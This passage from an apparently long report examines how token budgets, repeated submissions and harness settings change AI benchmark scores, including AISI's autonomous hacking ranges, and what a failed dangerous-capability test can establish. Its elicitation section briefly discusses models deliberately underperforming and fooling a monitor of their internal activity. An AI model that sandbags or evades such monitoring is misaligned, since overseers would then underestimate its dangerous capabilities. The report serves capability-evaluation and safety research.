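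If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score there is only a lower bound. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues measured the rise over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to points per tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61% at 10 million has a $g$ of about 3.3. They treated any $g$ below 1 as a plateau.

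A curve built this way cannot fall, because an attempt keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a good answer with a bad one. Some earlier studies found that working longer can make a model's answers worse, and this measure would not show that effect.

Which single number, if any, fairly summarizes the curve also depends on its shape. METR (2026) argued in July that a score at a fixed cost is not a satisfactory measure when returns do not level off, and suggested reporting the marginal return instead. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of spending, the natural measure is points per tenfold increase in spending. If they follow a power law, it is the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. With an elasticity of 0.3, for example, ten times the spending roughly doubles the score. A percentage score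 can't keep doubling for long, so points per tenfold increase is easier to use for most benchmarks.

### What the larger budgets added

To say what a larger budget adds, McFadyen and colleagues needed to know what evaluators normally allow. But of 61 published sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task. TerminalBench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of steps, so the researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used when those limits would have applied. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps came to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. The model presumably read most of those tokens rather than writing them, since an agent has to reread its earlier work at each step.

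The table shows the six models' average gain from the top of the typical range to the study's own cap. The last column converts this gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens, because some of the ranges are much wider than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
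| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have by far the largest gains, but the gains varied widely between models, by about ±11 points around the average for FrontierMath and ±10 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath gain is less than one and a half problems per model, out of 12, and the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

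The gain column shows only 1.3 points for TerminalBench, mostly because its cap is just 1.4 times the typical budget. It gained more per tenfold increase than Humanity's Last Exam, although a slope estimated over such a narrow range is unreliable. All six models were still improving when they reached the cap, so a larger budget could raise their scores further. Only HealthBench showed almost no benefit from a larger budget. Its budget grew more than 600-fold, but every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

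In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reported that larger budgets had raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points because they started at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the rise had occurred, whereas AISI measured the increase from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

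The units probably differ as well. AISI's figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions fits FrontierMath only as a relative increase. The FrontierMath score rose 11.7 points, from about 51% to 62.5%, which is a relative gain of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, it equals roughly 13 points, since scores on both software benchmarks end near two-thirds.

The fairer starting point depends on the budgets evaluators actually use. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. A published TerminalBench score therefore probably reflects a budget much closer to 1 million tokens on most tasks, which makes AISI's larger figure the better guide to what such a score misses. On SWE-Bench Pro, published limits range from 50 to 250 steps, or about half a million to 16 million tokens, so the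 fairer starting point varies with the published score being considered.

### Harder tasks, more often

An overall score can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it solves the same tasks more often. McFadyen and colleagues separated these two causes. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, which rules out most lucky successes. For those tasks, they measured reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, and efficiency, the number of tokens the model writes before it succeeds.

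Reach improved with newer models on all five benchmarks. AISI estimates by regression that a task of average difficulty was more likely to be within the newest model's reach than the oldest's, by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability also rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency clearly improved on only three benchmarks. Per solved task, the newest model wrote about half as many tokens as the oldest on HealthBench, a third fewer on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. Despite these average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

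A fixed budget may understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, which would make progress look slower than it is. AISI presents this as a general finding, and METR saw some reason to believe that new models make their largest difference at high spending, where they reach scores an earlier model could hardly reach at any price. Results on the five benchmarks only partly support AISI's general finding. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models did gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three, that gain had little to do with a model's age.

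One reason for the difference may be the length of the tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 of METR's software tasks and a set of hacking tasks. A task that takes a person a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work took millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase lets agents finish slightly longer ones, which would explain why the curves rise so smoothly. The scatter around this trend is large, but the trend fits the results on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

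Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending per task can rise. Models may be finishing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second kind of growth eventually makes a model too expensive to be worth using. An evaluator who refuses to spend a thousand dollars on one attempt may be ruling out an expense that a user would find cheap compared with a month of an engineer's salary.

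### Letting the model submit again

Part of the gain in these curves comes from letting the model submit more than once. The next table shows the rise from the model's first submission to its best level, and how many submissions produced 90% of that rise.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
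| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

HealthBench scores rose by 13 points or more with extra submissions but did not rise with a larger budget, probably because two or three medical answers fit comfortably into 16,000 tokens. The scale also differs, because for this analysis McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as correct if it scored above 0.38, the median over all attempts.

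Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, it nearly tripled the gain, and successful attempts took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it. Knowing that an answer was wrong seems to have kept the models searching when they would otherwise have settled on it. A programmer can often get similar feedback by running tests, but a person with a question from Humanity's Last Exam has no answer key to consult. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could solve by elimination, but elimination can also help when the answer is a small whole number.

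Newer models tended to gain less from extra submissions on the exam and TerminalBench, apparently because they got more tasks right the first time.

### Is the best submission the right one to count?

All these scores could be considered too generous. A model that submits a right answer and then four wrong ones, without feedback, gets full credit, but a user who received all five would not know which to trust, so even the score for a single attempt is partly a pass@k score.

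McFadyen and colleagues checked the objection by rescoring the no-feedback attempts, counting only the first submission or only the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then spoiled it. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. This must refer to the last submission, since first submissions scored 12.7 points lower. The findings about long and parallel attempts held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, another language model could often pick out the right submission, which recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

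So the objection is right about the level of the scores but affects their pattern less. For work like SWE-Bench Pro, the curve shows roughly what a user would get. For medical advice, the last submission would be a better measure, and the published curve is too high by an amount that the paper doesn't give.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can give them all to one attempt (serial sampling) or give 1 million to each of ten independent attempts (parallel sampling). Which works better depends on the task. If a task takes at least 3 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail, but the long one may succeed. If a task takes 50,000 tokens but the model picks the right approach only one time in five and then sticks to its choice, the long attempt succeeds 20% of the time, while at least one of the ten short attempts succeeds 89% of the time.

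McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on each benchmark at its full budget, using pass@k:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts, same total budget | Change | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | +0.283 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | +0.189 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | +0.063 | 5 to 10 million |
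| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | +0.028 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | +0.028 | 23 to 30 million |

The two benchmarks without tools gained a lot from ten attempts. On the other three, splitting the budget across ten attempts was worse than one long attempt until the total budget came close to the cap. Each attempt on these three has to build something step by step, and a tenth of the budget is often too little to finish.

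Because these are pass@k scores, 0.606 is an upper bound on what a vote over the same attempts could score on Humanity's Last Exam. The vote's score could be far lower, as it was for Minerva. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure votes, partly because there is no general way to vote over ten different software patches. Humanity's Last Exam has short answers, so a vote was possible there and would have shown how much of the 19-point gain someone without a checker could keep.

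The comparison also matches token limits rather than actual token use. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2% ran out of tokens. A single attempt therefore usually left much of its 5 million tokens unused, and some of the gain from ten attempts may come from using more tokens. Making a single attempt restart from scratch whenever it got stuck might close part of the gap.

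The HealthBench result needs even more caution. The score of 0.501 for one attempt is close to a half because the pass mark is the median. The grading is also noisy. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the researchers compared its grades with those of two stronger models on answers where those two agreed. Its error had a standard deviation of 0.24, which is large next to the pass mark of 0.38. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10, where one passing answer in ten is enough. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an answer that deserves 0.30 will pass about a third of the time, and ten such answers with independent errors would almost certainly include a pass. The errors tended to cluster on particular conversations, which weakens this effect, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from grading errors.

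On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 right ones, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from parallel attempts. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model gained less in 13 pairs on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath, 11 on each of the benchmarks without tools and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. Six models are too few for much confidence, since even a trend at least as strong as TerminalBench's, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

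Newer models also start from higher scores and have less room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some did worse with ten attempts than with one. This happened to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on FrontierMath, and to Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. These models seem to make better use of one long attempt, so splitting it into shorter ones lowers their scores more. Pass@10 with short attempts worked well for the models of 2024, but evaluators who rely on it may increasingly underestimate the newest ones.

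### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

Whether a model keeps improving for millions of tokens or stops early may depend on how its developers trained it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published in November by the research group Forethought, Tillman (2026) separates gains up to the amount of compute a model used per task in training from gains beyond that amount. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a problem during reinforcement learning may stop improving at that length, or it may keep improving at a million tokens, or a billion. Tillman believes early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped at the length they had reached in training. He calls improvement beyond that length compute extrapolation and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

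A single enormous training task shouldn't change the verdict, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the boundary at the compute per task, $N$, below which 99% of the training compute was spent. Two numbers then describe what happens past it. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If $f$ is the curve fitted below $N$, the slope at a larger amount of compute $C$ is the value of $p$ for which

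$$f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

equals the measured performance. For example, let a model gain 10 points per tenfold increase and reach 50% at $N$ = 100,000 tokens. The trend predicts 60% at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 55%, the slope is 0.5. If it stops improving at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20.

How much compute an evaluator needs to test with depends on whether the model can extrapolate beyond the amounts used in training. If it can't, a test at the largest of those amounts finds the top of the curve. If it can, there is no obvious place to stop, and Tillman expects this to make dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model extrapolates, because developers don't publish how much compute they use per training task. The curves of McFadyen and colleagues don't settle this either, because a model that still gains at 10 million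 tokens might be extrapolating, or its developer might have trained it on tasks of that length.

Tillman expects the highest ceilings in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can detect small improvements. Most of the benchmark results fit this expectation, including the flat curve on HealthBench. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to explain this way, because models improved without tools and, in half of the attempts, without feedback.

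There is also evidence that the curves eventually flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. It estimated that a model needs roughly 25 times as much compute at the time of use to match one trained with ten times the compute. Models with more training also scored higher at any given budget. Larger models gained more per token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones. These findings are consistent with curves that were still rising at 10 million tokens, because those curves may level off at 100 million. But they suggest that a weak model won't catch up with a strong one just by using more tokens.

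### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

More tokens don't help much if the software around the model discards them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified in November 2026. The model scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the adapted set-up as a "provider adapter".

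ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference in its September report on the previous model. With the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results at four levels of reasoning effort were:

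| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard set-up, the score rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort while the cost fell by nearly half, because a model that thought harder about each move needed fewer moves. A curve of score against cost would therefore slope downwards, and an evaluator who lowered the effort to save money would have paid more for a worse result. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered and every run cost less than the cheapest standard one. Changing the effort in the standard set-up would not have revealed the 99.9%, because the model lacked access to its earlier reasoning.

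OpenAI had noticed the problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model got past the first level with the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of the later models support it.

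The standard set-up is still useful because every developer's model is tested the same way, so 70.3% is the better number for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with a rival. The 100% is closer to what a customer who uses OpenAI's recommended settings would get. The gap also bears on the study by McFadyen and colleagues, who let the models summarise their earlier work in every run and so could not measure how much the summaries contributed. On long tasks, the summaries may affect scores as much as the token budget does.

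## 2026: larger budgets on hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute has directly tested whether a small budget can hide a dangerous capability, in this case hacking. The rising curves on TerminalBench and FrontierMath don't prove that it can, because repairing software and solving mathematics problems aren't dangerous in themselves. The institute has a private set of capture-the-flag challenges and several cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into on its own. A program can check whether the agent has succeeded, so evaluators can score even very long runs automatically.

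### Budgets of 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, a change that began with the models of November 2025. Earlier agents lost track of their work and struggled to recover from mistakes, so longer hacking runs mostly added cost, and it was reasonable for evaluators to keep them short.

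AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each ran part of its own private task set on frontier models released before and during that November. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the agent). Both let the models condense the record of their earlier work. All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more.

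In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's hypothetical example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so ten more points would take a budget of about 180 million tokens.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks, or about six in a set of 70 to 80, only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The 8% is a share of tasks, not a rise in the average success rate. Some of those six may have needed the larger budget only by chance, since a model that first solves a task at 12 million tokens might need only 8 million on another try. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the overall effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

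AISI also couldn't separate the agent program's contribution from the model's. All the models used the same type of program, so the program alone doesn't explain why newer models gained more. But a program that condensed earlier work better or worse could have shifted every curve.

McFadyen and colleagues plotted scores against token budgets for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, using 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts at each. All ten models were still gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so each final score is a lower bound. In July, AISI reported that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

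McFadyen and colleagues also estimate that the newest model used about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest, a larger reduction than on any of their other benchmarks. The newest model was also 49 percentage points more likely to be able to solve a task of average difficulty. As models improve, a fixed cap therefore leaves more room for old tasks, but it still cuts off some of the harder tasks that only the newer models can solve.

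### What the long runs cost

With the 50-million cap, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. That is a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model, though the total grows with the number of models and set-ups tested.

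Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at one task. Four succeed after spending $3, $4, $5 and $6, one succeeds after $40, and five would never succeed. The choice of cap then has this effect:

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
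| $4 | 2 | $39 | $19.50 |
| $6 | 4 | $54 | $13.50 |
| $40 | 5 | $258 | $51.60 |

A very low cap stops nearly every attempt too early, while a very high one spends money on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found in their own data that the cost per success falls and then rises as the cap increases. AISI suggests that evaluators set the cap where this cost is lowest, to get the most capability without overspending.

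The lowest point is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but stopping there can understate what the model can do. In the example, the $6 cap gives a success rate of 40% instead of 50%. If the $40 success had been the only one, the score under the cap would have been zero. An attacker with a valuable target might be willing to pay several hundred dollars to get in.

### Task length at two budgets

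AISI also measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can handle. Its 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. To estimate it, AISI fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Such curves usually have the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta \ln t)}}$$

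where $t$ is the human time and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fitted constants. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives $\ln t = (\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta$. The calculation can use only the successes that came within a chosen number of tokens, so one set of long runs gives a horizon for each budget.

For one recent frontier model, the horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million. For the frontier as of July 2026, AISI estimated roughly 2 hours at the smaller budget and 14 hours at the larger one.

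The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI post. That post also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour frontier, unless the 2 hours is a point on the fitted trend, which both models had far outperformed. The finding that a larger budget raises the estimate is well supported, but the sevenfold size of the increase is much less certain.

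The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. AISI had estimated from runs with 2.5 million tokens that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time was 4.7 months at the smaller budget, a 60% steeper slope would make it about 2.9 months at the larger one, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

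The larger budget made the trend line steeper because older models gained less from it than newer ones. If it had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the line would have moved up without becoming steeper. An official who relied on the low-budget trend would underestimate both what the models can do now and how quickly they are improving.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

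A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. Across the 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks that AISI analysed, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with human time $t$ roughly as a power law:

$$\text{tokens} \propto t^{\gamma}, \quad \gamma \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long thus needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The exponent implies a slower rise than AISI's round figures, which are thousands of tokens for a minute of work and billions for a week. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so at that rate thousands of tokens would become millions or tens of millions. The billions may reflect what agents used on very long projects rather than the least they needed.

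AISI's cyber range The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would cover about an hour and 40 minutes of human work. A model under that cap would have room for mistakes on a half-hour task but would fail a 20-hour task however capable it was.

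The rate isn't fixed, though. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest capture-the-flag tasks within 2.5 million tokens, which is far fewer tokens per hour of human work. AISI expects that the minimum may change as models improve, and these two results suggest it already has.

Several shorter attempts don't make up for a low token cap. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed on a given task varies fairly little between runs, so runs that stop well short of that number nearly all fail.

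The same paper gives some reason to hope that tests can use fewer tokens. Its full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or at most about 27 billion tokens. A statistical model fitted to 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens could already distinguish successive generations of models. But it is hard to predict from limited data which new tasks a new model will solve. Short runs may therefore show which of two models is better without showing whether the better one can complete a particular dangerous task.

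A curve that levels off can also mean different things. McFadyen and colleagues measured five models' progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps. The range is a single task, so these curves are weak evidence of how models would do on other networks.

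### Zero Energy

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak route for the agent to find. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the network's research systems and gave it no further guidance.

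AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |
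| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the usual 95% confidence level, twelve successes in twelve runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of the twelve runs used that many or more. If AISI had kept its March cap of 50 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored at most 50%. With a cap of 2.5 million, it would almost certainly have scored zero, because even the $50 run would be about 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token.

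GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less conclusive for the same reason. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The results show a large improvement between models under the same conditions, but they don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the ability.

Several of the test conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

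- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the released model would face refusals that the test did not include.
- The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- The systems lacked the latest security updates, and one of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.

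The configuration error matters most for interpreting the result because it effectively gave the agents a foothold inside the network from the start. Their success shows that they could take over a hardened network from inside, but not that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The test also lacked a security team, which is a large gap because defenders would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack. It had no penalty for setting off alarms either. In July, AISI had listed active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts among the features its ranges lacked. Zero Energy added some defensive tools but still had no active defenders.

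Other conditions probably lowered the scores. The agents had no internet access or human help, and Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better agent program, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The network's small size could have raised or lowered the scores, since a small network offers fewer ways in but also less to search through.

Some news coverage contrasted the fastest run's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares solving a test with building one. The five months don't measure how long a human attacker would need, so we can't use them to place Zero Energy on AISI's scale of task lengths.

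### Biology and chemistry

None of these studies plotted scores against token budgets for dangerous tasks in biology or chemistry. The March experiments covered only hacking, and AISI tested the link between human time and tokens only on hacking and software tasks. AISI suggests that extra compute may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. Feedback is often delayed in laboratory work, where it can take days to find out whether a procedure has succeeded.

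Of the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues used, HealthBench is the closest to advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure, because its medical questions have no automatic test for a right answer. HealthBench scores levelled off early, so if scores for laboratory advice follow the same pattern, a modest budget will show most of what a model can achieve in one attempt.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this doesn't hold for every scientific question. When the budget rose from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, models gained 8.3 points without feedback or tools, compared with 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right. Counting each attempt's best submission may have inflated the 8.3-point gain, but the result shows that a model can sometimes find better answers by working longer, even without feedback.

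Neither benchmark resembles a biological project that takes weeks. HealthBench tests replies to single conversations, which is closer to a novice asking for advice than to an agent designing and revising a series of experiments. The computational parts of such a project may behave more like software tasks, because the agent can run a program and see whether it works. For the laboratory parts, the number of experiments a person can run and report on may limit a model more than its token budget does.

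## 2026: what a low score on a dangerous task can establish

GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the Zero Energy network, but the UK AI Security Institute did not conclude that the model lacked the ability. A developer deciding whether to release a model often wants that stronger conclusion. It has a record of failed attempts, and it wants to infer that nobody who uses the model will get serious help with an attack. The inference needs four premises:

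1. The evaluators were at least as good at eliciting the model as any likely attacker.
2. They allowed enough tokens and enough attempts.
3. A model that fails the test tasks can't give serious help with the real attack.
4. The model tried to do well.

If any of these four premises is false, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

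### From a test to a bound on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the inference into steps. Evaluators choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model could insert into a company's code each month. They build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier parts of it, and elicit the model's best performance on the proxy. Then they extrapolate from that result to an upper bound on the risk measure.

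The extrapolation is most convincing when the proxy is an easy but necessary part of the attack. Suppose an attacker needs to find out why a laboratory procedure failed and can't do it alone. If a well-elicited model can't do this even for a simple procedure, it probably can't help that attacker complete the whole project. Failure on a complete attack is weaker evidence, because a person may be able to do the parts that the model gets wrong. For example, an agent that never finishes a 20-hour intrusion might still write the one program that a criminal group lacked.

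Elicitation has to allow for people who work harder on the model than the evaluators did. In what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team has more labour and skill than the attackers. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read the methods it publishes, just as the terrorists can.

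Even if nobody tampers with a model, real inputs may also bring out behaviour that the test didn't. Generalization-bounding elicitation tries to estimate the worst the model could do on such inputs. Redwood Research considers this much harder to assess than a comparison of labour and skill.

### Where prompting and fine-tuning fall short

Evaluators often prompt a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. This is convenient because they can use the same model to test every dangerous capability, but it can still underperform. It may keep some aversion to harmful tasks, although training it on a few dangerous tasks will probably remove that. It may also imitate people. For example, when told to fool a program that monitors its internal activity, it might write what a person would say to such an odd request instead of working out how to do it.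 A capable model might even fail on purpose to avoid consequences it expects from a high score.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself removes some of these problems, but it requires separate tasks for training and testing, and dangerous tasks are scarce. If an evaluator randomly splits ten tasks evenly between the two sets, and a model has a weakness that affects only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set and that training may never correct the weakness.

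Human demonstrations can also steer a model away from its own best methods. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to copy those people would check its ideas less often and might do worse. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and a few may not be enough to bring out a complex skill.

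Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model has to try a good strategy before training can reward it. Developers may have no practical way to train a model to show some of its abilities in a test. For example, a model that learned from tasks lasting days might also be able to learn on the job over a month.

These are mostly arguments about what could go wrong, with few measurements of how often it does. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Tests on password-locked models give evaluators some evidence, but they work only for abilities already observed. A model designed to underperform may also respond to training differently from one that underperforms for other reasons.

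### How many failures are enough?

Even with perfect elicitation and a perfect task, the number of attempts limits what an evaluator can conclude. Suppose a model fails $n$ independent attempts in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is consistent with a success rate of up to $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ per attempt. An attacker who makes $m$ attempts at the same task could then succeed with a probability as high as

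$$1 - 0.05^{m/n}$$

so only the ratio of the evaluator's attempts to the attacker's matters:

| Evaluator's failures per attacker attempt | Attacker's chance of success that the test can't rule out (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 |

An evaluator who makes as many attempts as the attacker and fails every time has therefore ruled out almost nothing. OpenAI's 30 unaided attempts on its simulated retailer all failed, which suggests that an attacker with one try has at most about a 10% chance of success. Establishing the same limit for an attacker with 100 tries would take roughly 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

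Evaluators rarely run that many attempts, but they can get more information from each one by recording how far the agent got. If one agent never gets past step 2 of 32 and another keeps failing at step 31, both score zero, but the second agent is probably much closer to success.

### Matching the score to the threat

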